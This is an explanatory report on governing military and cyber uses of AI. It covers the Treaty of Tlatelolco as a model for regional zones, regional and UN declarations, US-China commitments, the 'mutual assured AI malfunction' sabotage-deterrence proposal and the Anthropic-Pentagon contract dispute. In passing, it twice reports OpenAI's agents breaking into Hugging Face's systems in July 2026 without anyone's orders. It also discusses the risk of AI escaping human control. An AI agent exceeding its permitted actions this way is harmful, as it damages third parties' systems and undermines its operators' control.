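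In *Peace in Parts* (1971), the American political scientist Joseph Nye examined how the Organization of American States (OAS), the Organisation of African Unity and the Arab League had handled conflicts, and judged their contribution real but modest. In 1969 the OAS persuaded El Salvador to pull its army out of Honduras within weeks of the invasion. But when US marines landed in the Dominican Republic in 1965, the OAS could not remove them and instead lent its name to a joint force in which most of the troops were American. The European Union has since acquired far more power than any of these bodies. No other region has followed it very far, and even its members have kept most defence decisions for themselves.

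### The Treaty of Tlatelolco

The strongest precedent for regional arms control is the nuclear-weapon-free zone, whose members give up nuclear weapons and ask outside powers to respect the decision. Latin American governments created the first one in an inhabited region after Soviet missiles in Cuba nearly started a nuclear war in 1962. They signed the treaty in Mexico City on 14 February 1967. In its preamble, as given in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Treaty of Tlatelolco*, they explained that a nuclear weapon anywhere in Latin America would make its host a target and start a ruinous regional arms race. They therefore had reason to act regardless of what the United States and the Soviet Union did with their arsenals.

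The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone Treaties* (2026) contains the full text of the Treaty of Tlatelolco. Under Article 1, members promise to use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. They must prevent anyone from testing, using, making or acquiring nuclear weapons on their territory, and must not let another country store or deploy them there. They also promise not to take part in such activities elsewhere. A regional agency in Mexico City oversees the treaty, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a global body, inspects members' nuclear activities. If a violation might endanger peace, the members report it to the UN and the Organization of American States.

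Outside powers cannot join the treaty, so they sign one or both of its protocols. Under Protocol I, Britain, France, the Netherlands and the United States promise to keep the territories they govern inside the zone free of nuclear weapons. Under Protocol II, states that possess nuclear weapons promise to respect the zone, not to contribute to violations, and not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against its members. Britain ratified Protocol II in 1969, the United States in 1971, France and China in 1974, and the Soviet Union in 1979.

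The drafters also found a way round the veto. Article 29 set four conditions for the treaty to take effect: every eligible state in the region had to ratify it, the outside states had to join Protocol I, all the nuclear powers had to join Protocol II, and members had to conclude inspection agreements with the IAEA. Any one of these governments could have held up the treaty for ever. But each member could waive the conditions for itself and accept the obligations at once. Mexico did so in September 1967, and when Barbados became the eleventh in April 1969 there were enough members to set up the agency. (This is why dates for the treaty's start differ. Atomic Archive's *Latin America Nuclear Free Zone Treaty (1967)* uses April 1968, when El Salvador became the second state to accept it.)

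The reluctant states took much longer. Brazil ratified the treaty in January 1968 but did not waive the conditions until May 1994, so its ratification created no working obligation for 26 years. Chile waived them in January 1994, on the same day that Argentina ratified. Cuba completed the zone in October 2002. The CCW has no equivalent arrangement for its negotiations.

The Treaty of Tlatelolco worked without a global ban on nuclear weapons because its members mostly wanted assurance about each other. Brazil was safer if Argentina had no bomb, even if the United States had thousands. Most members gave up weapons they didn't have and couldn't afford. The nuclear powers also gave up little, since none of them had much use for nuclear weapons bases in Latin America after 1962. The treaty has no explicit rule on transit, and the United States ratified Protocol II on the understanding that members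 could still let its ships and aircraft pass through.

The treaty deserves only part of the credit for what followed. Argentina and Brazil both ran secret enrichment programmes while they stayed outside the zone. They changed course after civilian governments had replaced their military rulers, agreeing in 1991 to inspect each other's facilities and later becoming full members of the zone. The treaty gave the two rivals a ready-made commitment to accept once they trusted each other enough, but it could not create that trust. The outside powers' promises also had limits. Britain admitted in 2003 that ships in its 1982 Falklands task force had carried nuclear depth charges, though it said that none had broken the treaty.

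Governments have since created nuclear-weapon-free zones in the South Pacific, South-East Asia, Africa and Central Asia, and have often found it hardest to get the support of outside powers. The South-East Asian treaty of 1995 covers members' continental shelves and exclusive economic zones as well as their territory. The nuclear powers objected, partly because they feared for their navies' freedom of movement, and none of them signed its protocol in the first 25 years. The International Peace Institute (2010) recorded that China and Russia supported the protocol to the Central Asian treaty, while Britain, France and the United States still had objections. All five signed it in 2014, eight years after the Central Asian states signed the treaty.

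The South Pacific states avoided some of this trouble in their 1985 nuclear-free zone treaty. Members may not let anyone station nuclear weapons on their territory, but each decides whether to admit visiting foreign ships and aircraft. New Zealand could therefore turn away American warships that might be carrying nuclear weapons while Australia went on receiving them. This exception weakened the zone, but Australia, an American ally, would probably not have joined without it.

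### Could a region declare itself free of military AI?

A region could copy the structure of the Treaty of Tlatelolco, with a treaty for its members and a protocol for outside powers. The table adapts the three promises in Protocol II to autonomous weapons and to cyber attacks by AI agents. No government has proposed these versions.

| Promise by nuclear powers at Tlatelolco | Version for autonomous weapons | Version for AI-run cyber attack |
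|---|---|---|
| Respect the zone | Respect members' ban on making, buying, hosting or using autonomous weapons | Respect members' ban on launching such attacks or hosting the computers that run them |
| Do not contribute to violations there | Do not supply, station or test these weapons in the zone | Do not supply models or tools for attacks from the zone |
| Do not use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against members | Do not use autonomous weapons against members | Do not use AI agents to break into or damage members' networks |

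A regional zone free of autonomous weapons makes sense in principle because a drone, unlike a computer program, has a physical location. A government can refuse to buy drones or to let an ally base them on its territory. Latin America would be the natural place to begin, since its governments already belong to a nuclear-weapon-free zone and few of them urgently need to match a neighbour's drones. Eastern Europe would be among the last regions to adopt one, because of the same threat from Russia that led five of Russia's neighbours to announce that they were leaving the landmine treaty.

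Defining the weapon would be difficult. Tlatelolco covers a device with a distinctive physical effect, the uncontrolled release of nuclear energy. Autonomy depends on software, and an update can turn a drone that needs a pilot to choose its targets into one that finds its own. Members would have to promise not to install or use such software, and outsiders would find that harder to check than a promise not to own a bomb. Visiting warships would also be a problem, because many carry automatic guns that, once switched on, detect and shoot at incoming missiles without further orders. These are autonomous weapons under the usual definition, so a strict zone would keep out most large navies. The drafters could exempt weapons that fire only at missiles and other munitions or, as the South Pacific states did, let each member decide whether to admit visiting ships.

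A promise not to use the weapons would restrict outside powers more than its nuclear counterpart did. No nuclear power seriously expected to use a nuclear weapon against Peru, but the United States does use conventional force in the region. In September 2025 it began attacking boats in the Caribbean that it accused of carrying drugs, and a government that conducts such operations would be slow to rule out a new type of weapon for them. A regional zone could still be worth having if the United States did not sign, because it would limit what neighbours buy and use against each other. Tlatelolco, similarly, was in force for most of its members before the Soviet Union ratified Protocol II.

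The analogy works badly for cyber attack. A missile in Cuba is in one place, but an attacker in one country can use a model on servers in a second to break into a hospital in a third. Csernatoni (2024), in *Governing Military AI Amid a Geopolitical Minefield*, points out that people can copy and spread AI models far more easily than nuclear weapons. A victim usually cannot tell whether a person or an AI agent typed the commands, so it could not show that an outside power had broken this particular promise. Governments would also be reluctant to sign, because most large states routinely break into foreign networks to spy. The promise would not cover criminals, or accidents like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without any government's orders.

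A narrower pledge would be more useful. Members could promise not to damage each other's hospitals, power grids and water systems by any cyber means, and invite outside powers to do the same. Nobody would then need to prove that AI had been involved. But a group of UN experts recommended in 2015 that states refrain from such attacks on critical infrastructure in peacetime, so a regional pledge would mainly add local contacts and quicker warnings. These would help defenders, but the pledge would fall far short of creating a zone free of AI-run attacks.

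### Regional calls for a treaty

The regions that have made the strongest statements have asked for a global treaty and have not tried to create such a zone. On 23 and 24 February 2023, officials from nearly every country in Latin America and the Caribbean met in Costa Rica and adopted the Belén Communiqué, agreeing to work together for the "urgent negotiation" of a binding international instrument on autonomy in weapons. Just Security's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*, by two Human Rights Watch specialists, contrasts this with an American draft declaration and a Dutch-led call to action from the same month, neither of which sought new law. The communiqué does not commit any signatory to give up a weapon, and it names no forum for the talks. Article 36's *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* finds some value in leaving the forum open,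 because the communiqué treats work outside the CCW as normal and includes Caribbean states that do not take part in the CCW.

The Caribbean Community (CARICOM) was more specific that September. Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference* reports that its members committed to work for a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable, are uncontrollable, or target people, and regulate the others. They also raised the concern that criminal gangs might obtain the weapons, a regional worry that gets less attention in Geneva. The ICRC's *Regulating autonomous weapons* lists further texts from the Americas that year, including an OAS General Assembly resolution and a communiqué from Central American governments.

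West African governments followed in April 2024, when the members of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) met in Sierra Leone. They adopted a communiqué that called for urgent talks on a binding instrument with specific prohibitions and regulations, according to Reaching Critical Will's *ECOWAS member states call for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* (2024). ECOWAS's *Freetown Communique* (2024) recalls that in 2021 the African group at the Geneva talks had asked for such an instrument and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights had called for meaningful human control.

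The votes broadly matched these declarations. When the First Committee backed negotiations in October 2026, none of the five opponents came from Latin America, the Caribbean or West Africa. allAfrica reports that Nigeria and Sierra Leone, both ECOWAS members, co-sponsored the resolution with Egypt. Brazil, Mexico and Panama then helped propose the talks in Geneva.

It is hard to say how much the declarations contributed, because most of the world voted the same way and many of these governments had supported a treaty for years. Regional meetings probably helped most where a foreign ministry had no specialist on the subject and could adopt a position its neighbours had already worked out. But a government that votes for a treaty can still buy the weapon in the meantime, and the signatories have not used the simplest regional option, which would be to bind themselves first.

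### The African Union and ASEAN

The African Union (AU) has had more trouble agreeing on a position for the whole continent. In June 2024, its 15-member Peace and Security Council asked the AU's executive for frameworks on military AI and a report every six months. In March 2025, it repeated its request for a common African position and also asked for an African charter on AI. The *March Monthly Digest 2025* (2025) from Amani Africa, a research organisation in Addis Ababa, criticised the council for making new requests without following up on its old ones.

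In October 2025, after a briefing by the ICRC, the African Union Peace and Security Council called for faster work on a common position on humanitarian law and AI in warfare (Amani Africa, *October Monthly Digest 2025*, 2025). The position was still unfinished in April 2026. In the council's *Communiqué PSC/MIN/COMM.1339 (2026)*, ministers again asked officials to speed up the work, and supported rules in line with humanitarian law and meaningful human control. In *From Optimism to AI Realism*, Dersso and Habu (2026) thought the council had become more realistic about the risks of AI but should pay closer attention to autonomous weapons and algorithmic targeting.

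African states remained divided in October 2026, when most voted in favour but Burundi and the Republic of Congo abstained. The delay does not mean that the AU is incapable of agreement. Its Peace and Security Council adopted a common position on international law in cyberspace in January 2024 (African Union Peace and Security Council, 2024). A similar text on military AI would not be binding, but African states could take it into the Geneva talks. In *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, Spiniello (2026) sees coordinating members before global negotiations reach their final stages as the AU's best opportunity in AI policy generally.

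ASEAN's defence ministers have concentrated on acquiring AI. At Penang on 26 February 2025, they made four commitments (ASEAN, 2025). In one, they promised to promote responsible use and said that accountability "can never be transferred to machines". The other three are to share technology and training, build joint knowledge through ASEAN's cyber defence bodies, and add AI to the work of expert groups that also include outside powers. RSIS, a Singaporean research school, reads the statement as a sign of commitment to improving members' AI capabilities. The statement sets no limit on any weapon and does not call for a treaty.

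This made the statement easy to sign for 10 governments (Timor-Leste joined ASEAN later) whose armies and relations with China differ widely. No ASEAN member opposed the October 2026 resolution, but the Penang text had contained no request to support it. The expert groups may prove more useful than the principles. They belong to a wider forum in which ASEAN's defence ministers meet those of the United States, China, Russia, India and four other countries, so South-East Asian officers already have a place to ask the great powers how they use AI near the region's borders. If ASEAN wanted outsiders to sign a protocol, it could first raise the idea there.

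### NATO and the European Union

NATO and the EU control money and equipment, which gives them ways to influence military AI that the other regional bodies lack. NATO, a military alliance of 32 North American and European states, set out principles for responsible use in its 2021 AI strategy. It can turn such principles into technical standards that allied forces use when they plan and buy together. In 2025 it bought its own version of Maven, the American targeting software, for its operational command. As a buyer, it can write requirements for human approval and record-keeping into its contracts. However, *The EU and Military AI Governance* (Creutz, Javadi and colleagues, 2024) argues that the strategy itself did little more on responsible use than restate a commitment to international law.

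NATO's principles have not produced a common position on a treaty either. In Geneva, the United States opposed negotiations that Belgium, an ally, had helped propose. Members of an alliance can agree on how their forces should use a weapon and still disagree about whether the law should restrict it.

The EU has little formal power over defence, and its AI Act excludes military systems. Csernatoni nevertheless wants it to lead a coalition for global rules and to draw up its own framework for military and dual-use AI, based on the Act's levels of risk. She argues that the EU's joint defence programmes show that its members can coordinate on sensitive matters. Creutz and colleagues, however, doubt that the EU can settle on a single vision for military AI. They recommend that it work through many partnerships, especially with states that share its values.

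The EU has one binding rule on autonomous weapons, which restricts what its defence fund can pay for. The European Defence Fund has about €8 billion for joint military research and development between 2021 and 2027. Its regulation bars it from funding the development of lethal autonomous weapons that leave no possibility of meaningful human control over the decision to strike people. Nobody outside the EU can veto this rule. But it covers only EU funding, so a member state can still pay for such a weapon from its own defence budget.

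## The case for national control and agreements between leading powers

American and Chinese companies build nearly all the leading models, so the US and Chinese governments have direct legal power over most frontier development. The UN has no such power, and the European Union can regulate these companies only through what they sell in Europe. Supporters of national control conclude that Washington and Beijing should each govern their own developers and make agreements with each other where both see a benefit.

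In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues that because so few firms work at the frontier, a state can oversee them without a huge increase in its own capacity. He proposes that government-licensed private bodies certify developers who volunteer, and that those developers be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. He would leave autonomous drones to existing law.

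### The American position

Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, put the American case to the Security Council on 23 September 2026. "A prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator," he said, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. He thought elected representatives should make the rules for their own people, and urged other countries to do the same. He accepted international dialogue, but said it could not be allowed to "drift towards global governance", A News reports. (The administration calls all AI "superintelligence", or SI, because President Trump thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake.)

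The administration also fears that rivals would capture a global body. In *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), the White House complained that Chinese companies had influenced international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. A UN vote in November 2026 gives this fear some support. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that a General Assembly committee approved a draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over American and EU objections. Russia wrote the draft, and Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua and Burkina Faso co-sponsored it, according to the Russian outlet CNews. The draft excluded military uses and warned against a few companies and states monopolising AI.

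A majority in the UN General Assembly can pass a text that most Western governments dislike, but the Assembly can only recommend, and the United States can veto any binding resolution in the Security Council. Capture by a hostile majority is a serious worry if a new regulator could license models by majority vote, but it is a weak reason to refuse common incident reports, which would give that majority very little to control.

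American officials do want some cooperation. In its *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), the United States called UN control of AI "counterproductive" and reserved the right to act alone against cyber attackers, but it also said that UN members should go on promoting a secure cyberspace through the First Committee. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects the United States and China to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Neither kind of cooperation would let anyone outside the United States overrule an American decision.

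Kratsios cited several domestic measures, including government work with developers on testing, clearinghouses that coordinate fixes for software flaws, and existing criminal law. Six days after he spoke, Trump and the leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. There is no legal penalty for breaking the commitments, and a company that pays its own auditor has some influence over the audit. Even so, the Accord covers several of the most important developers, unlike the September declaration by Finland, Norway and their co-signatories.

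The appeal to sovereignty is less convincing for countries that build no frontier models. In February 2026 Kratsios told a summit in New Delhi that "real AI sovereignty" meant owning and using the best technology, and he invited governments to build with American components (White House, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, a State Department essay by Helberg (2026), argued that countries trying to build every layer for themselves would stay a generation behind. That may be good economic advice, but a country that relies on American models has little control over its supply, even though it can still make its own laws. In June a US government decision made two of the most capable American models unavailable worldwide for 18 days (Rasser, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*,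 2026).

### Why a leading state avoids binding itself

Realist scholars of international relations start from the fact that no world government can make states keep their promises. John Mearsheimer argued in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994) that institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power and have little influence of their own. Joseph Grieco had argued in 1988 that states care about relative gains. A government may refuse a deal that benefits both sides if its rival would benefit more, because the rival could later turn the difference into military strength.

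A state leading in AI has the most to lose from equal limits. Trump made this point after meeting Xi Jinping in September 2026, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

The early nuclear age fits this account. In 1946 the United States, which had the only atomic bombs, proposed an international authority to control dangerous nuclear work, but it planned to keep its bombs until the controls were operating. The Soviet Union, which was building its own, wanted the bombs destroyed first. The two countries first limited their long-range missiles in 1972, when each could already destroy the other.

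Poison gas provides a rough test of the claim that agreements hold when each side can retaliate. Britain, France and the Soviet Union joined the 1925 ban on its use, but reserved the right to use gas against an enemy that used it first. Germany and Britain both held large stocks in the Second World War and did not use them against each other on the battlefield. Italy, also a party to the ban, gassed Ethiopian troops and civilians in 1935 and 1936, when Ethiopia could not retaliate with gas. The European armies also had other reasons for restraint, including doubts about how useful gas would be in a fast-moving war.

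Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) explains how the threat of retaliation can sustain an agreement without a court. Suppose two states decide each year whether to keep a limit on some weapon. Each gains 3 points a year while both comply. If one cheats while the other complies, the cheater gains 5 points that year, but neither trusts the other again and each gets 1 point a year afterwards. Both value a point next year at 90% of a point this year. Keeping the agreement is then worth 3 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 30 points, and cheating is worth 5 + 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 14 points, so both states do better by complying.

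Two changes to the example can reverse this result:

- **Hidden cheating.** If the other side takes *k* years to notice, cheating is worth 50 − 40 × 0.9ᵏ points. This passes 30 when *k* reaches seven.
- **A decisive lead.** Suppose there is a chance *q* that the first year of cheating puts the cheat permanently out of reach, so that it collects 5 points a year for ever. Cheating is then worth 14 + 36*q*, which exceeds 30 once *q* is above about 44%.

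Judging by these invented figures, agreements between rivals seem easiest to sustain when violations are visible and no single violation is decisive. Large fleets of armed drones come fairly close to meeting both conditions, because armies have to build and deploy them, which gives rivals time to notice and respond. Frontier AI may meet neither, since a company can train a model in secret and some governments think that the first to reach a certain level of capability would win outright. Cyber attacks fall far short of the first condition, because a victim that cannot identify the attacker doesn't know whom to punish.

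Some of the evidence also fits realism poorly. In 1969 President Nixon gave up biological weapons although the American programme was very advanced. His advisers thought the weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal and might give poorer states a cheap way to threaten the United States. A government with the best cyber capability could reason similarly, because criminals and small states can also use a model that finds flaws in hospital networks. But the Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme, which fits the argument about hidden cheating.

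### Deterrence by sabotage

The most developed proposal for managing the rivalry without a treaty is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They imagine a state close to building AI that can improve itself with little human help. If the project succeeds, that state might be able to disarm everyone else. If it fails, the result might be an AI that nobody controls. Rivals would suffer in both cases, so they would have reason to stop the project before it finished.

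Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe how a state could stop a rival's bid for dominance through AI. It would begin with espionage, then covertly corrupt training runs or damage equipment. If that did not work, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb them. In their account, each state knows that the others have these options, so none makes a bid for dominance. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes much of the relationship between the great powers. To make it more stable, they would have governments explain what would trigger an attack, build data centres far from cities, and consider inspections. Beyond deterrence, their strategy includes keeping chips and model weights away from terrorists.

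MAIM needs no vote and very little trust, and it accounts for AI making cyber sabotage easier. But knowing when to act is difficult. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argued that spies might miss a breakthrough that needed less computing power than expected, or mistake ordinary work for a bid for dominance. A state could then fail to act in time or attack for no reason. The RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr (2025) doubted the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear threat is meant to stop a rival from using a weapon, while MAIM threatens an attack on a rival that is still developing one. The Soviet Union and the United States did not bomb each other's weapons laboratories, and an attempt could have started the war both wanted to avoid.

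Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They said the analogy with nuclear weapons was never meant to be exact. Rivals could detect the most dangerous projects without seeing everything, because those projects would use very large amounts of computing power and employ people whom spies could recruit or monitor. They argued that some uncertainty about the trigger is normal in deterrence and that talks could reduce it. They also thought the alternatives were worse, since nothing would slow an unchecked race and a treaty would be hard to obtain without some pressure.

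The reply is good on whether a rival would eventually learn about a large project, but weaker on timing. Companies automate their research gradually, so there may be no moment at which a project clearly becomes a bid for dominance. Sabotage may also delay a project by only a few months if the developers keep copies of their work. MAIM was designed for a contest over superintelligence and would not restrain drone attacks in Sudan or criminals who rent a model for a few hundred dollars.

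Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in an essay published on 22 November 2026 that he found it "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a vastly superior intelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Deterrence between states would not remove that danger if both sides kept advancing at the same pace.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

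A threat to sabotage a rival's data centres is safer if the two governments can talk during a crisis. In *US-China Multilateralism in the Age of Military AI*, Araya and He (2024) argued more broadly for agreements between the most technologically advanced states, which they thought could help to prevent a great-power war and provide a basis for wider norms. They cited Cold War arms control as a precedent. The United States and China have since moved some way towards such agreements, but none of their three commitments is a treaty.

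| | November 2024 | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | A channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits | Humans take part in military decisions that use AI |
| Text | A short affirmation by both governments | Separate summaries of a summit | No joint written text |
| Left undefined | Which supporting systems AI may run | Which incidents count and what each side must disclose | Which operations are "major" and what a human must do |
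| Checking | None | None | None |

Presidents Biden and Xi made the 2024 commitment at a meeting in Peru. Its scope is very narrow. A president could satisfy its wording by making the final decision personally, even if AI had detected a supposed attack, judged it genuine and drawn up the options, all within a few minutes. The promise was still easy to make and probably useful, since neither leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war and each benefits from hearing the other rule it out.

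Trump and Xi agreed on the incident channel in Washington in September 2026. American and Chinese officials had discussed AI before the summit, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" but did not explain what would count as an incident or what notice each side would give, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, CBS News reports.

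The channel could be the most practical of the three for cyber operations. If an American company's agents accidentally broke into a Chinese network, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, Washington could explain before Beijing treated the intrusion as an attack. But Beijing might not believe the explanation, because a government that had ordered a real attack might give the same one. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described the channel as something the two countries were still establishing, so it may not have been working yet.

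The White House had said the dialogue would hold its next meeting by November, but it is unclear whether it did. Bessent said before leaving for China that the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Trump and Xi discussed AI there, but accounts of the trip in VOA, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* and Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* mention no formal session of the dialogue.

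The newest commitment is the vaguest. Bessent described it in a television interview on 20 November, after the leaders' meeting, but VOA notes that none of the written statements from the talks included it. He said first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should begin without a person involved. The first version would cover even a single drone, while the last would let a commander approve an offensive and leave thousands of drones to choose their own targets within it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

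Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with people. This is already a problem with targeting software such as Maven, because an officer may have to approve many targets quickly. The understanding also seems to leave out most cyber operations. Bessent said in the same interview that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using.

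### The vote on AI in nuclear command

The nuclear powers were less willing to accept human control when the demand came from the General Assembly. On 1 December 2025 the Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, on AI in the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. Every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), so China, which is not among the listed opponents, must have abstained.

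In its 2025 resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of these systems as a whole. It cited the 2024 US-Chinese affirmation with approval. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies stating that AI would not initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons, and to report voluntarily to relevant forums on how they were carrying them out.

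In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), the three Western nuclear powers jointly said that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the possible benefits of AI, and repeated their commitment to human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. In its *Explanation of vote* (2025) on that group of resolutions, the United States referred to the joint statement for further detail and blamed China and Russia for the lack of progress on nuclear arms control. Russia has argued more generally that existing international law is enough for military AI and that the expert talks in Geneva are the right place to discuss it.

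The Western objection has some basis, because the Assembly mentioned AI's benefits only for disarmament and its verification, although better software might also help officers recognise a false alarm. But the joint commitment already goes further than the US-Chinese affirmation, since it covers information that leads to a decision as well as the decision itself. Publishing a policy would have been a small further step. The likelier obstacle was the principle of global governance. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that when the United States voted against a wider resolution on military AI that autumn, having supported a similar one in 2024, its delegation said the text risked leading to a "global governance regime".

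Supporters of great-power agreements can fairly say that these governments accept limits they have worded themselves, and that 118 votes did not change any command system. Other states can reply that a nuclear war started by a software error would kill their citizens too, and that private promises do not let them know what the nuclear powers allow. At a UN conference on the nuclear ban treaty in December 2026, 75 states again called for full human control, ETV Bharat reports. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended.

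### Anthropic and the Pentagon

If each state governs its own developers, the limits on military AI depend on politics inside that state. In the United States in early 2026, those limits depended partly on contract terms. In July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic barred customers from using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts, and in February he gave Anthropic until the 27th to accept.

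Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage American systems. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same night.

The Pentagon said it had no plans for either of the disputed uses, but it objected to a supplier having a say. Companies that sell missiles, by comparison, do not choose the targets. Congress, the courts and elected leaders decide what the armed forces may lawfully do, while a company's managers are not accountable to the public those forces defend. Commanders would also have reason to worry that a software maker might decide, in the middle of an operation, that its terms forbade the next step.

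Anthropic replied that it supported most military uses, but that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person. It also thought surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. Agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. The company added that the threats against it were contradictory because they implied Claude was both a danger to the armed forces and indispensable to them, since Hegseth had raised the possibility of using emergency powers to compel the company to supply it.

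Anthropic sued, and the courts disagreed. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case, giving more weight to the Pentagon's control over vital technology during a war than to one company's financial losses.

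The Pentagon has the better argument about who should set military policy, but Anthropic has the better one about the punishment, because the department could have ended the contract and bought from another company. Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, also condemned the punishment. Despite the dispute, by the autumn Anthropic was one of the six companies carrying out the White House Accord.

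The episode also showed that one supplier's refusal can achieve little if its competitors are willing to sell. OpenAI said its agreement included similar limits, but it tied them largely to existing law and Pentagon policy. That policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" in autonomous weapons but does not ban them, and a defence secretary can rewrite it. Congress could make the limits more durable by putting them into law.

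Chinese companies are even less able to refuse, because a 2017 law requires organisations to help with the state's intelligence work. Xi could probably impose a limit on Chinese developers more quickly than an American president could get one through Congress, and he could remove it just as quickly without anyone abroad finding out.

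## The case for several levels at once

Some scholars and diplomats think global, regional and national bodies should each govern the military and cyber uses of frontier AI that they are best suited to handle, rather than leave everything to one level. They accept that this arrangement would be untidy.

### Regime complexes

Political scientists call this arrangement a regime complex, meaning a set of overlapping institutions that govern one subject without a single authority above them. Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term in 2004 in a study of crop genes, which were covered by separate agreements on farming, trade, patents and biodiversity. In *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011), Robert Keohane and Victor placed institutions on a scale from a single body that makes comprehensive rules to scattered bodies with hardly any connection between them. A regime complex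 lies in the middle, with separate but loosely linked parts.

Keohane and Victor thought states had understandable reasons for ending up with a regime complex. Governments want different things, so no single agreement suits them all, and they prefer to start small when they don't know what a commitment will require. In a regime complex, willing states can act on one part of a problem while talks on another are stalled, and they can revise one part without reopening the rest. Keohane and Victor thought some regime complexes were better than others, and judged them partly by whether their rules are compatible, whether anyone is accountable for the results, and whether states can tell what they are supposed to do.

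Roberts, Hine, Taddeo and Floridi (2024), in *Global AI Governance*, judged that AI already has a regime complex, though a weak one, and that strengthening it was more realistic than building a central body. Military AI certainly has enough parts for a regime complex, including the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, several General Assembly resolutions, a series of summits and NATO's principles, but whether anything links them is less clear.

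### One central body or many

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance Be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp drew on the history of other international institutions and found arguments for and against centralisation.

A central body has more authority. Governments drafting environmental treaties take care not to break the rules of the World Trade Organization, because most of the world's trading nations belong to it and it has a procedure for settling their disputes. No forum on military AI has comparable authority.

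Central bodies also need fewer staff to follow. A foreign ministry with two disarmament specialists can follow one negotiation closely, but not six. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* warned in July 2026 of "process fatigue", since the UN had recently run working groups on biological weapons, cyber security and outer space as well. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) points out that every state has a mission in New York, but some have none in Geneva. Scattered talks therefore favour the countries with the most diplomats, which are seldom the ones most threatened by foreign drones.

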